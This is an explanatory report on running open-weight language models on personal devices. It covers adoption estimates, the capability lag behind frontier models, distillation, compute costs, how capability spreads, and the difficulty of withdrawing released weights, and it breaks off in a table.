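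Download counts can be too high or too low as a measure of how many devices run a model. They can be too high because one enthusiast may download five quantized versions of the same model to compare them, and automated software tests download the same file repeatedly. They can be too low because a company can download a model once and copy it to a thousand laptops. Even a reliable count of Ollama or LM Studio users would overstate how many people run models locally, since both programs now also offer cloud models. Internet scans for exposed Ollama servers undercount local use, because they find only the machines that owners have left reachable from the public internet.

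The only firm statement about use concerns a different sort of model, one that comes with the phone rather than one the user chooses and installs. According to MacRumors, Apple told investors in January 2026 that a majority of people with a compatible iPhone were using Apple Intelligence. This is good evidence that people will use a model on their own device when somebody else has set it up, but not that they will look for one themselves.

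Linux may be a fair comparison for local models that people set up themselves. It is free and well documented, and it appeals to people who want control of their own machine, but getting it takes deliberate effort. By Judd's figures, 4.2% of Steam systems run Linux, or about 3.3% excluding SteamOS, the version Valve installs on its own devices. If local models are about as popular among owners of the 100 million machines with 12 GB or more, about 3 million of those machines run one. The true number could easily be 1 million or 10 million. Programmers are probably more interested in local models than gamers are, and any count of users would be higher if it included people who tried a model once and deleted it.

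Local running could quickly become more than a hobby despite the low number, because people whose devices can already run a model need to do little more than download one. At 100 megabits per second, an 8-billion-parameter model of 4.5 GB takes six minutes to download and a 32-billion-parameter model of 18 GB takes 24. Ordinary consumer networks can also carry such downloads at scale. According to figures reported by PC Gamer, Steam users download an average of 274 petabytes of games and updates a day, equivalent to about 60 million copies of the smaller model. A popular game or browser that included a model could put one on more machines in a week than all the hobbyists have since 2023.

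## How capable these models are

People who call a local model "capable" may mean that it is close to the best in existence, or that it is good enough for a particular job, such as summarizing a contract or fixing a bug. A model can be good enough for a job even if the best models are far ahead of it.

Capability lag is the time between a frontier model (one of the most capable in existence at a given date) reaching some level of performance and a model that runs on a personal device matching it. If the lag stays at 12 months, home models never catch up with the frontier, but each December a good home computer can do what frontier models could do the December before. This gap matters to anyone competing with users of the best models. For a task of fixed difficulty, including a dangerous one, what matters is when home models become able to do it.

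At the end of 2026, the best models for a gaming PC or a well-equipped laptop are probably about a year behind the frontier on broad tests. They are further behind on long tasks they have to carry out by themselves, and phone-sized models are weaker still.

### The 2025 baseline

The usual reference point is a 2025 study by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. It compared the best open-weight models that fit on one gaming graphics card with the best models of any kind.

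Epoch first worked out how large a model each card could hold. It allowed 0.54 bytes per parameter for 4-bit weights, 6.6 GiB for the KV cache of an 8,000-token text and 2 GiB for everything else. (A GiB is about 7% more than a GB.) This put the limit at 28 billion parameters for the 24 GB RTX 4090 and 40 billion for the 32 GB RTX 5090.

Epoch then used four measures of capability. GPQA Diamond is a set of graduate-level science questions, and MMLU-Pro tests knowledge and reasoning across many subjects. The Intelligence Index, from the testing company Artificial Analysis, combines several tests into one score. On LM Arena, people choose between two models' answers, and their votes determine the models' Elo ratings, as in chess. For each measure, Epoch fitted one straight line through the leading small models and another through the frontier models. The average time between the lines was 7.4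 months on GPQA Diamond, 7.3 on MMLU-Pro, 6.3 on the Intelligence Index and 12.4 on LM Arena, which Epoch summarizes as a lag of 6 to 12 months.

In Epoch's data, for example, OpenAI's o1 scored 75% on GPQA Diamond in December 2024. EXAONE 4.0, a 32-billion-parameter model from LG that fits on an RTX 5090, scored 74% in July 2025.

Epoch warns that developers of small open models are more likely to tune them for specific benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer. Consistent with this, the lag is longest on LM Arena, the only one of the four measures without an answer key. But small models' LM Arena scores were rising by 125 points a year, compared with 80 for frontier models, so the gap there was closing.

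The size limits were also generous, because 8,000 tokens is short for a model that reasons at length. Epoch notes that reasoning models can average 20,000 tokens per answer, which would raise the cache to 15 GiB. That would leave room on an RTX 5090 for about 25 billion parameters instead of 40 billion.

### The lag in 2026

GPQA Diamond can no longer measure the lag, because the best models now score close to the maximum. Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped it from the Intelligence Index in September for that reason. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into a single scale for both small and large models, is a better tool. The table uses scores Epoch AI had published by September 2026.

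| Small open model | Released | ECI | Frontier model with the closest score | Lag | Gap to the best model at the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 (14 billion) | December 2024 | 131.0 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024 | 6 months | 6 points |
| gpt-oss-20b | August 2025 | 136.8 | o1-mini, September 2024 | 11 months | 11 points |
| Gemma 4 31B | April 2026 | 142.4 | o1, December 2024 | 15 months | 16 points |
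| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | April 2026 | 145.0 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | 12 months | 14 points |

These lags are rough estimates. Epoch's 90% interval for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B runs from 142.1 to 148.1, which would put the lag between 8 and 16 months. Epoch also hasn't scored every small model, and a better one it missed would shorten the lag. Four models are too few to show that the lag is growing.

The last column is more informative. Epoch found that the frontier rose by 6 points a year before reasoning models appeared in September 2024 and by 14 points a year afterwards. Even if home users are still 12 months behind, the gap has grown from 6 points to 14.

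The best ECI score has since risen again, to 173, according to Epoch AI's *Qwen 3.5 Flash (hosted 35B-A3B)*, so April's Qwen model is now 28 points behind. A home model would need to score about 155 this December to be exactly a year behind the frontier, because GPT-5.2 Pro reached that score in December 2025.

Two newer models may be near that level. On August 10, 2026, Meta released Muse Glimmer, a dense 30-billion-parameter model that takes about 18 GB at 4 bits. It scored 35 on the Intelligence Index, according to Artificial Analysis' *Muse Glimmer* (2026), compared with 30 for Gemma 4 31B, 38 for Qwen3.6 27B and 57 for Meta's closed model, Muse Spark 1.2. Muse Glimmer came within a point of Kimi K2.5, an open model from January with about a trillion parameters. Kimi K2.5 has an ECI score of 148, which the frontier passed in the summer of 2025, so Muse Glimmer was about 12 to 14 months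 behind the frontier.

Four days later Alibaba released Qwen3.8 27B, which is slightly smaller and scored 52. Willison (2026), in *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*, calls it "truly astonishing" and notes that it came within a point of open models with 753 billion and 1.7 trillion parameters. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the three highest-scoring models a month earlier, scored 59, according to Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026). The models that Qwen3.8 27B tied with or nearly matched have ECI scores between 152 and 156, which the frontier reached between November 2025 and February 2026. This implies a lag of only six to nine months.

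That figure warrants some caution because the Intelligence Index has changed a great deal since August. Artificial Analysis has added harder tasks and more private tests, which developers can't train for. On the current version, its *Qwen3.8 27B* page lists the same model at 20 instead of 52, and its *Muse Glimmer* page lists Meta's model at 6, down from 35.

The models haven't got worse, and scores from different versions of the index aren't comparable. The order of the small models is also much the same. But Muse Glimmer had two thirds of Qwen3.8 27B's score in August and has less than a third of it now, so the easier tests didn't show how large the difference between the two models was. They may also have understated the gap between small models and large ones. A year is therefore a safer estimate of the lag than six months, at least until somebody measures the newest small models on a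 wide set of private tests. Two newer models, Qwen4 35B A3B and Inkling 2 Mini, already rank ahead of Qwen3.8 27B in Artificial Analysis' *Vergleich kleiner KI-Modelle mit offenen Gewichten (4B-40B)*, a German-language ranking.

### A million ordinary questions

None of this shows whether a local model is good enough for the things people ask. Saad-Falcon and colleagues tried to find out, in the study that also compared the energy efficiency of local and data-centre chips. They gave more than 20 local models about a million questions. Half a million were prompts people had sent to ChatGPT, another half million were reasoning problems, and the remaining 38,500 came from two multiple-choice exams, MMLU-Pro and the graduate-level SuperGPQA. Every question was "single-turn", meaning the model got one prompt and gave one answer.

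The researchers checked answers to the exams and reasoning problems against known correct answers. Chat prompts have no correct answer, so another model, GPT-4o, compared the local model's reply with one from Qwen3-235B, a large open model. A win or a tie for the local model counted as a success. This is a lower bar than matching the best model overall, because Qwen3-235B was only the best open model of August 2025.

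| Model | Questions answered successfully, on average | Weights at 4.5 bits each |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 49.6% | 2.3 GB |
| Qwen3-8B | 57.5% | 4.5 GB |
| Qwen3-14B | 60.0% | 7.9 GB |
| Qwen3-32B | 69.5% | 18 GB |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 71.4% | 68 GB |

(The 32-billion figure comes from a separate part of the study, where the smaller Qwen models scored within half a point of the figures here.)

Even the 4-billion-parameter model, a 2.3 GB file, handled half the questions. The best single model, GPT-OSS-120B, is too large for all but a few million personal devices. But Qwen3-32B did almost as well and fits on a 24 GB graphics card.

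The study's headline figure is higher, at 88.7%, but this is the share of questions that at least one of the 20-odd models got right, not any single model's score. A user could reach it only by keeping all the models on disk and always knowing in advance which one to ask. Luck also raises the figure, because MMLU-Pro questions have ten options, and if 20 models guessed independently at random, at least one would be right 88% of the time (1 − 0.9²⁰). By the same measure, the local models together beat the best of three frontier models on three of the four sets of questions. The paper attributes this to having more models to choose from.

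Another problem with the 88.7% is that the paper's results for reasoning problems are hard to reconcile. In the main results, at least one local model solved 88.3% of them, but in an appendix that breaks the results down by occupation, the share is 63.0%. A more useful figure comes from the paper's simulation of a system that sends easy questions to local models and hard ones to the cloud. The simulation used only four local models, the largest with about 20 billion parameters, and at least one of them could handle 80.7% of the questions. This figure still assumes that the system always chooses the best model for each question, but all four models would run on an ordinary gaming PC.

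Results also vary by task and subject. The best local model succeeded on 88.9% of chat prompts and 64.9% of reasoning problems. Nearly half the chat prompts concerned arts, entertainment and media, where a good answer is partly a matter of taste. In architecture and engineering, at least one local model solved only 40.8% of the reasoning problems.

The results were worse on a phone. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model at 4 bits got 38.0% of a smaller set of questions right on an iPhone 16 Pro, compared with 44.5% on a high-end Mac. It took an average of 37 seconds per question on the phone and 3.5 on the Mac. Most devices that can run a model are phones, so this is probably the most representative result in the study.

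The study also reports that the best local model's success rate rose from 23.2% in 2023 to 48.7% in 2024 and 71.3% in 2025. Part of that rise came from bigger machines, because the 2023 model fit in 24 GB of memory and the 2025 model needed a 128 GB Mac. Comparing models of the same size removes this effect. Llama-3.1-8B, the 2024 model, scored 48.7%, and Qwen3-8B scored 57.5% a year later. That gain of 8.8 points is good progress for an owner who bought no new hardware, but it is much smaller than the 22.6-point rise in the best local model's score over the same year.

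### Long tasks

A single question is the easiest case for a small model. Much of the recent interest in AI concerns agents, which work through a task in many steps by calling software tools and reading the results. A model that is only slightly less reliable at each step can be far less useful over a whole task, because errors add up. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish 50 steps without a mistake 61% of the time, but at 95% per step this falls to 8%. Real agents catch and repair some of their mistakes, so they succeed more often than these figures suggest.

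Models scored much lower on the agent tests in Saad-Falcon and colleagues' appendix than on the single questions. On GAIA, a set of 165 assistant tasks that require tools, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model running on a Mac with 128 GB of memory succeeded 6.4% of the time. GPT-OSS-120B, which had answered 71.4% of the single questions correctly, completed 28.2% of 80 command-line tasks. The researchers used these tests as a sanity check on their energy findings, which also held on the agent tasks. The scores are weak evidence about the models' limits, partly because the larger Qwen3-235B did even worse on GAIA, at 5.5%, which suggests that the software around the models limited their performance.

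Newer small models are much better agents. Artificial Analysis found that Qwen3.6 27B completed 61% of the tasks in a later version of the same command-line test, and Muse Glimmer 52%. The company also runs GDPval-AA, in which models produce documents and other files for realistic office tasks, and the results are compared in pairs. Muse Glimmer scored 953, just below the human baseline of 1,000. Qwen3.6 27B, which fits on a 24 GB card, scored 1,141, which by the usual Elo formula means beating the human baseline about 69% of the time.

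The gap is still large on longer tasks. On Vending-Bench 2, which has a model run a simulated vending-machine business, Epoch lists a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model from February 2026 at $463 and the best model at $16,843. Tasks that require many steps with tools make up 60% of the weight of the current Intelligence Index, on which Qwen3.8 27B fell to 20. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes one part of the index as work from multi-week business projects, with thousands of source files and up to 500 steps per task. The median score for comparable open models is 11, so Qwen3.8 27B is unusually good for its size.

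Alderson objects to local agents more because of the hardware than the models. Tool descriptions can take up 4,000 tokens before the agent has read a single email, and that is about the most that Apple and Google let their built-in phone models handle. Running a model hard for long also makes a phone heat up, drain its battery and slow down. Alderson expects most people to keep using cloud models for most purposes, and thinks on-device models will struggle with even basic agent work for the next year or two.

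The memory part of this argument has weakened since then, at least for computers. Most of Muse Glimmer's layers look back over only a short stretch of text, so its KV cache can be as small as 1.8 GB at 128,000 tokens. In its study, Epoch allowed more than three times as much memory for 8,000 tokens. A 30-billion-parameter model still does not fit on a phone with 4 GB of memory to spare, however small its cache is.

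The claim about speed is better supported. Qwen3.8 27B takes an average of 28.8 minutes per Intelligence Index task on hosted servers that write 64 tokens a second, which works out to about 110,000 tokens per task. In *Qwen 3.8 27B is excellent, but it defaults to wildly overthinking things*, Willison (2026) got between 15 and 30 tokens a second from a 17 GB version of the model on two expensive home machines. At that speed, an average task would take one to two hours, not counting the time to read the input. With its default settings, the model took 21 minutes to draw a pelican riding a bicycle and spent nearly all of that time reasoning.

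Turning the reasoning down saves time but lowers accuracy, especially on harder tasks. In an April report, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Qwen3.5 27B dropped only from 42 to 37 without reasoning, while writing a quarter as many tokens. On the current, harder index, Qwen3.8 27B drops from 20 to 10 without reasoning. Its "low" setting is a reasonable compromise, scoring 16 and taking about a third less time per task.

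Qwen3.8 27B is already useful for shorter jobs. Willison connected it to a coding agent and asked how a large program handled logins, and it gave a solid answer drawn from many files. It also wrote and tested a small file converter that did what he needed. He thinks it would have been competitive with the best closed models a year earlier, and says only its slowness keeps him from using it every day. Speed matters less if the agent can work overnight, which many home users would find acceptable.

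### Why small models keep improving

Epoch gives three reasons why home models have kept pace. Open-weight models have been scaling up about as fast as closed ones, graphics cards have improved, and developers have learned to use distillation.

Distillation means training a small "student" model on the output of a large "teacher". In the simplest version, the teacher answers a great many questions, and the student learns to predict the teacher's answers word by word, including the reasoning. This takes nothing more than access to the teacher's text. A developer that has the teacher's weights can do better, because the teacher produces a probability for every possible next token. The student then learns to minimize

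**loss = −Σ p(teacher) × log p(student)**

where the sum runs over all possible next tokens. Ordinary text reveals only which word came next, while the teacher's probabilities also show how good each alternative would have been. The student gets more information from each example, and the examples themselves are cleaner than most of the internet.

Distillation can improve a model substantially and quickly. In January 2025, DeepSeek released its large reasoning model R1 along with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on R1's output. In Epoch's data, that Qwen model scored 62% on GPQA Diamond, compared with 47% for Alibaba's own version of the same size from four months earlier. Muse Glimmer is also a distilled model. Its teacher was Meta's closed Muse Spark, according to *Muse Glimmer 30B*, a page by Doubleword, which hosts the model.

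Distillation also helps explain why the lag is fairly stable. Each new frontier model is a better teacher, so small models soon improve too. But a student model rarely surpasses its teacher in all areas, and the developer has to build the teacher first.

Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, tried to measure how fast small models improve. They define a model's capability density as

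**density = effective parameters ÷ actual parameters**

where the effective parameters are the number that a model from a fixed reference family would need to do equally well. A 4-billion-parameter model that performs like an 8-billion reference model has a density of 2. They found that the density of the best open models doubled about every three months. If so, the size needed for a fixed level of performance halves every three months.

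Epoch's data allows a rough check of the densing law. Qwen2.5 32B scored 47% on GPQA Diamond in September 2024. Less than 11 months later, Tencent's Hunyuan-4B scored 61% with an eighth of the parameters. The law would predict that a model about 11 times smaller could match the older score, so it fits this result fairly well. But on MMLU-Pro, which depends more on knowledge, Hunyuan-4B scored 52% and Qwen2.5 32B scored 70%. Part of the GPQA gain also came from longer reasoning, which saves memory but takes more time.

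### Whether the trend can continue

The densing law can't literally hold for long. If capability per parameter kept doubling every three months, the abilities of today's 30-billion-parameter models would fit into about 7 million parameters by the end of 2029. That is a 4 MB file, too small to hold the facts a useful assistant needs.

Small models are weakest on factual knowledge. BestHub's *Open-Source Small LLMs Reach GPT‑5‑Level Intelligence* summarizes tests from spring 2026 in which Qwen3.5 27B and Gemma 4 31B came close to GPT-5 overall. On a test of factual recall that penalizes wrong answers, they scored −42 and −45, compared with −10 for GPT-5. When Muse Glimmer couldn't answer a question correctly on the same test, it made up an answer 82% of the time, compared with 49% for Qwen3.6 27B. These two models are nearly the same size, which suggests that training can make a small model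 less likely to invent answers, even if it can't give the model all the knowledge of a larger one. A local model can also look things up, though that usually requires an internet connection.

Home models can keep improving without the densing law, because the owner of a 24 GB card needs better models of the same size, not smaller ones. Models of that size can probably still improve, since developers are still finding better training methods and the best teacher models are much stronger than they were a year ago. Hardware will help less than it did. The move from the RTX 4090 to the RTX 5090 raised Epoch's size limit from 28 to 40 billion parameters, but memory is now so expensive that another such step looks unlikely in 2027. If frontier models keep growing but the memory in home machines doesn't, the lag between frontier and home models could lengthen somewhat, especially on tasks that need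 broad knowledge or long stretches of work.

The lag also depends on what companies choose to publish. Alibaba, Meta and Google have recently given away models of about 30 billion parameters while keeping stronger ones to themselves. If these companies stopped, smaller developers could still distill from models they could reach over the internet. But they would have less computing power, and unless a large model's weights were public, they could learn only from the text it produced.

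## Who gains capability, and how much

AI capability can be unevenly distributed even if a good home computer can do what the best models did about a year ago. Its distribution covers at least three things: what level of AI people can use, how much of it they can use, and who can make new models. A student with a gaming PC and a company with 10,000 data-centre chips can download the same open-weight model, so they can use the same level of AI. But the company can run vastly more copies of it and may be able to train its successor, which the student can't do.

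### Falling costs have two effects

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, work out what happens as training gets cheaper. They start from the money, *i*, that somebody spends on computing power ("compute") for training. Hardware turns the money into arithmetic operations, at a rate *f_h*, and algorithms turn the operations into performance, *p*, at a rate *f_a*:

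**p = f_a(f_h(i))**

The number of computing operations a dollar buys doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021, and the number needed for a given accuracy in image recognition halved every nine months. Together, these trends cut the cost of the same result by a factor of about 3.6 each year, or about 160 over four years. Actual prices fell about that fast. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

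As training gets cheaper, more people can afford a given level of performance (the access effect), and any given budget buys a higher level than before (the performance effect). In an example from Pilz and colleagues, a large developer reaches a new capability first, followed by a mid-sized company and then an individual. By the time the individual reaches it, the large developer is well ahead again.

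Both effects can happen at once, as a made-up example shows. Suppose a model's performance rises by one point each time its compute grows tenfold. A laboratory with $1 billion to spend on compute is then six points ahead of a hobbyist with $1,000. If compute becomes ten times cheaper, both gain a point. The gap is still six points, but the hobbyist can now do what used to cost $10,000. Whether this makes the two more equal depends on what an extra point is worth.

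For some tasks, a small gain in performance makes little difference. Classifiers have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a more accurate one hardly helps anybody. Summarizing a letter probably has a similar ceiling, not far above what models on home devices can do. On tasks like these, the access effect outweighs the performance effect, and latecomers catch up.

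In direct competition, the performance effect usually matters more. Pilz and colleagues give the examples of trading and lawsuits, where someone with a small lead can win most of the reward. A local model can help a tenant write a better legal argument, but the tenant may be no more likely to win if the landlord's lawyers use a frontier model. Leaders also benefit when a capability appears suddenly at a certain level of performance, because for a while only they have it. They can use that time to build their model into software that customers already depend on, and may keep those customers after rivals catch up.

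The largest developers have also been spending more each year, which widens the gap. AI companies' investment in compute rose thirtyfold between 2013 and 2021.

### What a download changes

The basic version of this analysis assumes that people can use only the models they train themselves. Pilz and colleagues later relax this assumption, noting that when a developer publishes a model's weights, everyone else can skip the cost of training. This exception is very important when people can run models locally. OpenAI spent at least $4.6 million on compute to train GPT-3 in 2020, while somebody who downloads a much better model today pays nothing for its training. Anyone whose device has enough memory, including people who intend to misuse the model, can use it on the day of its release instead of waiting for training to become cheap.

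The best models remain closed, so people can use them only on the provider's terms. In October 2026, Google initially restricted its strongest model, Gemini 4 Carbon, to a group of trusted cyber defenders (Rijo, 2026, *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*). The same month, it removed two of the three models available to free Gemini accounts.

Releasing a model's weights also helps people who are already powerful. Everyone gets the same file, but an organization with thousands of chips can run thousands of copies at once. How much AI a person or organization can use therefore depends on their hardware, even when the weights are free.

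### Ten million home machines

Suppose ten million people each run a model at home for two hours a day, at 30 tokens a second. Two hours is 7,200 seconds, so together they produce

**10,000,000 × 30 × 7,200 = 2.16 trillion tokens a day**

Ten million is about three times the earlier rough estimate of how many machines now run local models, and a tenth of the number that have at least 12 GB of usable memory.

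Alphabet, Google's parent company, said in October 2026 that its model APIs, which let other companies' software use its models, were processing nearly 32 billion tokens a minute, or about 46 trillion a day. Google as a whole was processing 3.2 quadrillion a month in May, according to Fortune (2026). 李 (2026) reports in *火山引擎发布豆包大模型2.1 Pro 豆包日均Token使用量已突破180万亿、两年增长1500倍* that ByteDance's Doubao models had passed 180 trillion a day by June. TechNode's *China’s daily AI token usage tops 500 trillion as compute demand grows* (2026) puts the total for China at more than 500 trillion a day.

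| Provider or country | Tokens a day | Ten million home machines as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Google's model APIs, October 2026 | 46 trillion | 4.7% |
| All of Google, May 2026 | about 105 trillion | 2% |
| ByteDance's Doubao models, June 2026 | 180 trillion | 1.2% |
| China, June 2026 | over 500 trillion | 0.4% |

These shares are probably too low, because the providers' totals almost certainly include both the tokens that models read and those they write, while the home figure counts only those written. If a typical request has 8,000 tokens of prompt and 1,000 of answer, a home machine that reads 500 tokens a second and writes 30 would take about 49 seconds to process it. Ten million such machines would then process about 13 trillion tokens in two hours, or 29% of the traffic on Google's APIs. The actual share depends on how long people's prompts are, which Google doesn't publish.

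Even 29% would be a large share for hobbyists, but providers are growing quickly. By Rijo's figures, Google's APIs handled 7 billion tokens a minute a year earlier, so home users would have to more than quadruple their output every year to keep the same share. Tokens from a 30-billion-parameter model are also less useful on hard tasks than tokens from Gemini 4.

### One home machine and one rented chip

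A data-centre chip generates far more tokens than a home machine, mainly because it can serve many people at once. Generating a token requires reading the model's active weights from memory, and a home machine does this for one user. A server can batch requests, reading the weights once to generate the next token in each of a hundred conversations.

Signal65's *AI On-Premises* (2025) measured this on one Nvidia H200 chip running GPT-OSS-120B. With one user, the chip generated 188 tokens a second. With 128 users, it generated 31 a second for each of them, 3,968 in total, while drawing 680 watts. That gave each user the speed of the home machine in the example for about 5 watts. A gaming PC can use several hundred watts to serve one person at that speed. Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that data-centre chips are at least 1.4 times as efficient, but they ran one question at a time on both kinds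 of chip, so their figure leaves out most of the gain from serving many users at once.

A server can also run all day. At 3,968 tokens a second, one H200 generates 343 million tokens in 24 hours, while the home machine generates 216,000 in its two hours. One H200 therefore generates as many tokens a day as about 1,600 home machines, and about 6,300 H200s would match all ten million.

Nvidia's newer B200 chip is faster. SemiAnalysis' *GPU rankings* lists it at 44,489 tokens a second with the same model, at 50 tokens a second for each user. Eight ninths of those are prompt tokens, so the chip writes about 4,900 a second. Signal65's *AMD Instinct MI355X vs NVIDIA HGX B200* (2026) puts the average rental price of a B200 at $7.80 an hour in July 2026. At that price, a million written tokens cost about 44 cents, including the prompts, and the home machine's daily output would cost 9 or 10 cents.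 If a gaming PC draws 400 watts and electricity costs 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, its owner pays about 12 cents for power alone to produce the same output.

Someone who rents a whole chip for one conversation won't get this price, because most of the chip's capacity sits unused. Companies that host open models can get it by running many customers' requests on the same chip. A company that owns its chips pays even less. SemiAnalysis' *gpt-oss 120B · Performance per Dollar* estimates a cost of 2 to 8 cents per million tokens of prompts and answers combined, depending on how fast each user's answer has to arrive.

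### Whether compute is now the limit

Grogan (2026) argues in *The End of the Foundation Model Era* that training large models no longer gives a company a lasting advantage, that open-weight models have caught up, and that running models is becoming the main cost of using AI. If this is right, compute, rather than access to weights, now limits what most people and organizations can do.

Neither is much of a limit for ordinary conversation. The home machine's 216,000 tokens are about 160,000 words, far more than anyone would read in an evening.

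Agents use tokens much faster. Qwen3.8 27B needs around 110,000 tokens for an average task on the Intelligence Index, so the home machine could complete about two such tasks a day. A small firm that wanted to run a thousand a day would need 500 home machines, or it could pay a host about $50 a day if the host's costs for that model were similar to those for GPT-OSS-120B. Compute limits what people can do with their own devices, but for moderate amounts of work they can get around this cheaply by paying a host. The limit is serious for organizations that want millions of agents, and for people who can't or won't send their data to someone else's server.

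Access to weights still matters for tasks that open models can't do. More compute helps if a program can check the answers, since the user can run the model fifty times and keep the attempt that works, but it doesn't help much when nobody can tell which attempt is right. Grogan's claim that open models have "reached frontier performance" was too strong in March 2026 and looks even less accurate now, because models that run at home are about a year behind and even the large open models trail the best closed ones. So compute mostly determines how much AI people can use, while developers' decisions about what to publish still determine how capable the AI they can use without a provider's permission is.

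### The personal computer as a precedent

People who expect local AI to spread power often compare it to the personal computer. Early computers were mainframes, which institutions owned and people used through terminals. *How AI's future will echo the rise of the PC* (Ahn, 2026) argues that today's AI is at the mainframe stage, and that moving it onto personal devices will broaden access and speed up innovation, as PCs did. Saad-Falcon and colleagues point out that PCs spread once they could meet people's needs within the power limits of a personal device, without having to outperform mainframes. This followed decades in which computing per watt doubled every year and a half.

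One benefit of running a model locally is privacy from both the provider and governments. *What's the Future of AI Language Models as a Decentralized Technology?* (Stanley, 2025) cites a security centre's proposal that AI companies share "suspicious patterns of user behavior" with the US government. People might reasonably want to ask about an illness, or search their old emails, without a company or a government watching.

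Ahn also hopes for more variety among models. If every investment firm relied on the same central model, one bad assumption could push them all into the same trades. Firms that adapted their own models would make different mistakes. This is plausible, though models adapted from the same few families may still share many faults.

Independence from providers matters to governments as well as individuals. The US government designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in early 2026 and excluded it from government contracts. Grogan takes the dispute as evidence that states will want models they can run on their own terms, which open weights allow. Open weights reduce the power of AI companies, but they may give more power to governments than to their citizens.

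One objection to the PC comparison is that people may not want to run their own AI. Stanley compares this to email, where anyone can set up a server but most people use Gmail or another big service because it's easier. Stanley still thinks the option is valuable as an "escape valve". A provider has to treat its customers better if they can leave.

Stanley also lists developments that would favour local models, including a plateau in frontier capability, better small models, and demand for specialized models or privacy. Small models have improved a great deal since the essay appeared in August 2025. But frontier models haven't plateaued, so cloud models have kept the advantage Stanley thought they might lose.

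### Using a model and making one

The PC comparison doesn't extend to what owners can make. Someone who bought a PC in 1985 could use it to write programs to sell, and some of the biggest software companies began that way. A person with a local model can also use it to write software, but can't make another model of that kind on the same machine.

A standard rule of thumb puts the arithmetic for training at 6 operations per parameter per token. For a 30-billion-parameter model and 20 trillion tokens of text, a realistic amount today, that comes to

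**6 × 30 billion × 20 trillion = 3.6 × 10²⁴ operations**

A gaming card that sustained 100 trillion operations a second would need more than 1,100 years to do the arithmetic. Ten million such cards could do it in an hour, but they would have to exchange results constantly, and home internet connections are far too slow for that.

Fine-tuning, or further training of a finished model, is much easier. By the same rule, training on another 10 million tokens takes about five hours. Methods that train a small add-on and leave the quantized weights unchanged can run on a 24 or 32 GB card. An owner can therefore teach a model a company's terminology, a new writing style or a neglected language. This gives the owner real control over the model's behavior, but someone else has to supply the model first.

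The cost of making a model from scratch is harder to estimate. Grogan estimates that training cost about $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019 and $500 million for GPT-4.5 in 2025, but also cites DeepSeek-R1, which reportedly cost under $6 million and matched OpenAI's o1. Many companies and most governments could afford $6 million, but that figure excludes the earlier research, the failed experiments and the staff. The performance effect also applies here, since the largest developers can read about DeepSeek's methods and use them with far bigger budgets. Google evidently still expects a great deal of compute to be worth having, since Fortune reports that it planned to spend $180 to $190 billion on infrastructure and other capital projects in 2026, up from $31 billion in 2022.

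A few developers decide which open models exist. They choose the sizes, the languages, the training data and what the models refuse to do, and they can stop publishing at any time. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) treats weights as one of several layers needed for AI, alongside data, compute, energy, and knowledge and evaluation. A company can give away the weights and keep the rest. Critics call it "openwashing" when a release sounds more open than it is.

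The other layers can also be shared. Garrido-Merchán describes BigScience, a collaboration that trained an openly licensed language model on a publicly funded supercomputer, and programmes in the United States and Europe that give researchers access to public computing power. These efforts spread the ability to make models more than another model download would. But they are expensive, and only a handful of firms and states still have access to frontier clusters.

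### Personal devices as national capacity

Some researchers at Stanford see personal devices less as a way to spread power than as spare capacity for a whole country. Dunnmon, Narayan and colleagues, in *Maximizing American Gross Domestic Intelligence with Hybrid Inference*, define a country's "gross domestic intelligence" as

**GDI = intelligence per watt × min(power available, power the chips can use)**

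where intelligence per watt measures how much useful work the models do with each watt. The smaller of the two power figures sets the limit. China, they argue, has plenty of electricity but too few good chips. The United States has the chips but can't connect data centres to the grid fast enough, and local opposition and worries about electricity prices have contributed to the cancellation of $18 billion of projects and the delay of another $46 billion.

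Laptops and desktops already have chips and a power supply. Dunnmon and colleagues estimate that Americans own 70 to 80 million PCs and Macs with AI chips, most of them idle for most of the day. They propose "hybrid inference", in which a program called a router sends each question to either a local model or the cloud. They think this would add 30 to 40% to the country's usable inference capacity and raise GDI two- to fourfold for single questions. When Saad-Falcon and colleagues simulated this split, it used 64% less energy and cost 59% less than sending everything to the cloud.

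The capacity figure looks optimistic because it assumes that every machine is on and running at full load. If 75 million machines each drew 50 watts for AI at the same time, they would use 3.75 gigawatts, as much as several very large data centres. If each ran for two hours a day, they would average about 0.3 gigawatts.

The savings in energy and cost also come largely from using smaller models, and a provider could use the same router to send easy questions to a small model on its own servers. The simulation also had the cloud handle only 16 requests at a time. In Signal65's test, going from 16 users to 128 tripled a chip's output, so a busy data centre would probably have lower costs than the simulation assumed.

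The argument about the grid is stronger, because homes and offices already have electrical connections with some spare capacity, while connecting a new data centre can take years. Moving easy questions onto personal devices would free data-centre chips for harder work, even if each answer used somewhat more energy.

Running capable models on consumer devices wouldn't necessarily give the devices' owners more power. Apple, Microsoft or Google could build the local model and the router into the operating system, and decide which questions stay on the device and which model answers them. The owners would then provide the chip and pay for the electricity, but have no more say over the AI than they do now.

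## Why a released model is hard to withdraw

Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, write that open-weight models "come with no undo button".

Withdrawing a released model means ending its availability and use. The copies people already have are hard to withdraw, but a developer can still stop distributing new ones, ask websites to delete theirs and publish a corrected version, and each of these steps makes some difference. Withdrawal has at least five parts, some much harder than others.

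| Part of a withdrawal | Who can do it | What stands in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping new downloads from the official page | The developer or the hosting site, within minutes | Very little |
| Removing copies from other hosts | Each host, after a request, a copyright claim or a court order | New file names, hosts abroad, file-sharing networks with no central server |
| Ending the use of copies people already hold | Each owner, or the police if possession is a crime | Nobody has a list of the owners, and the model works offline |
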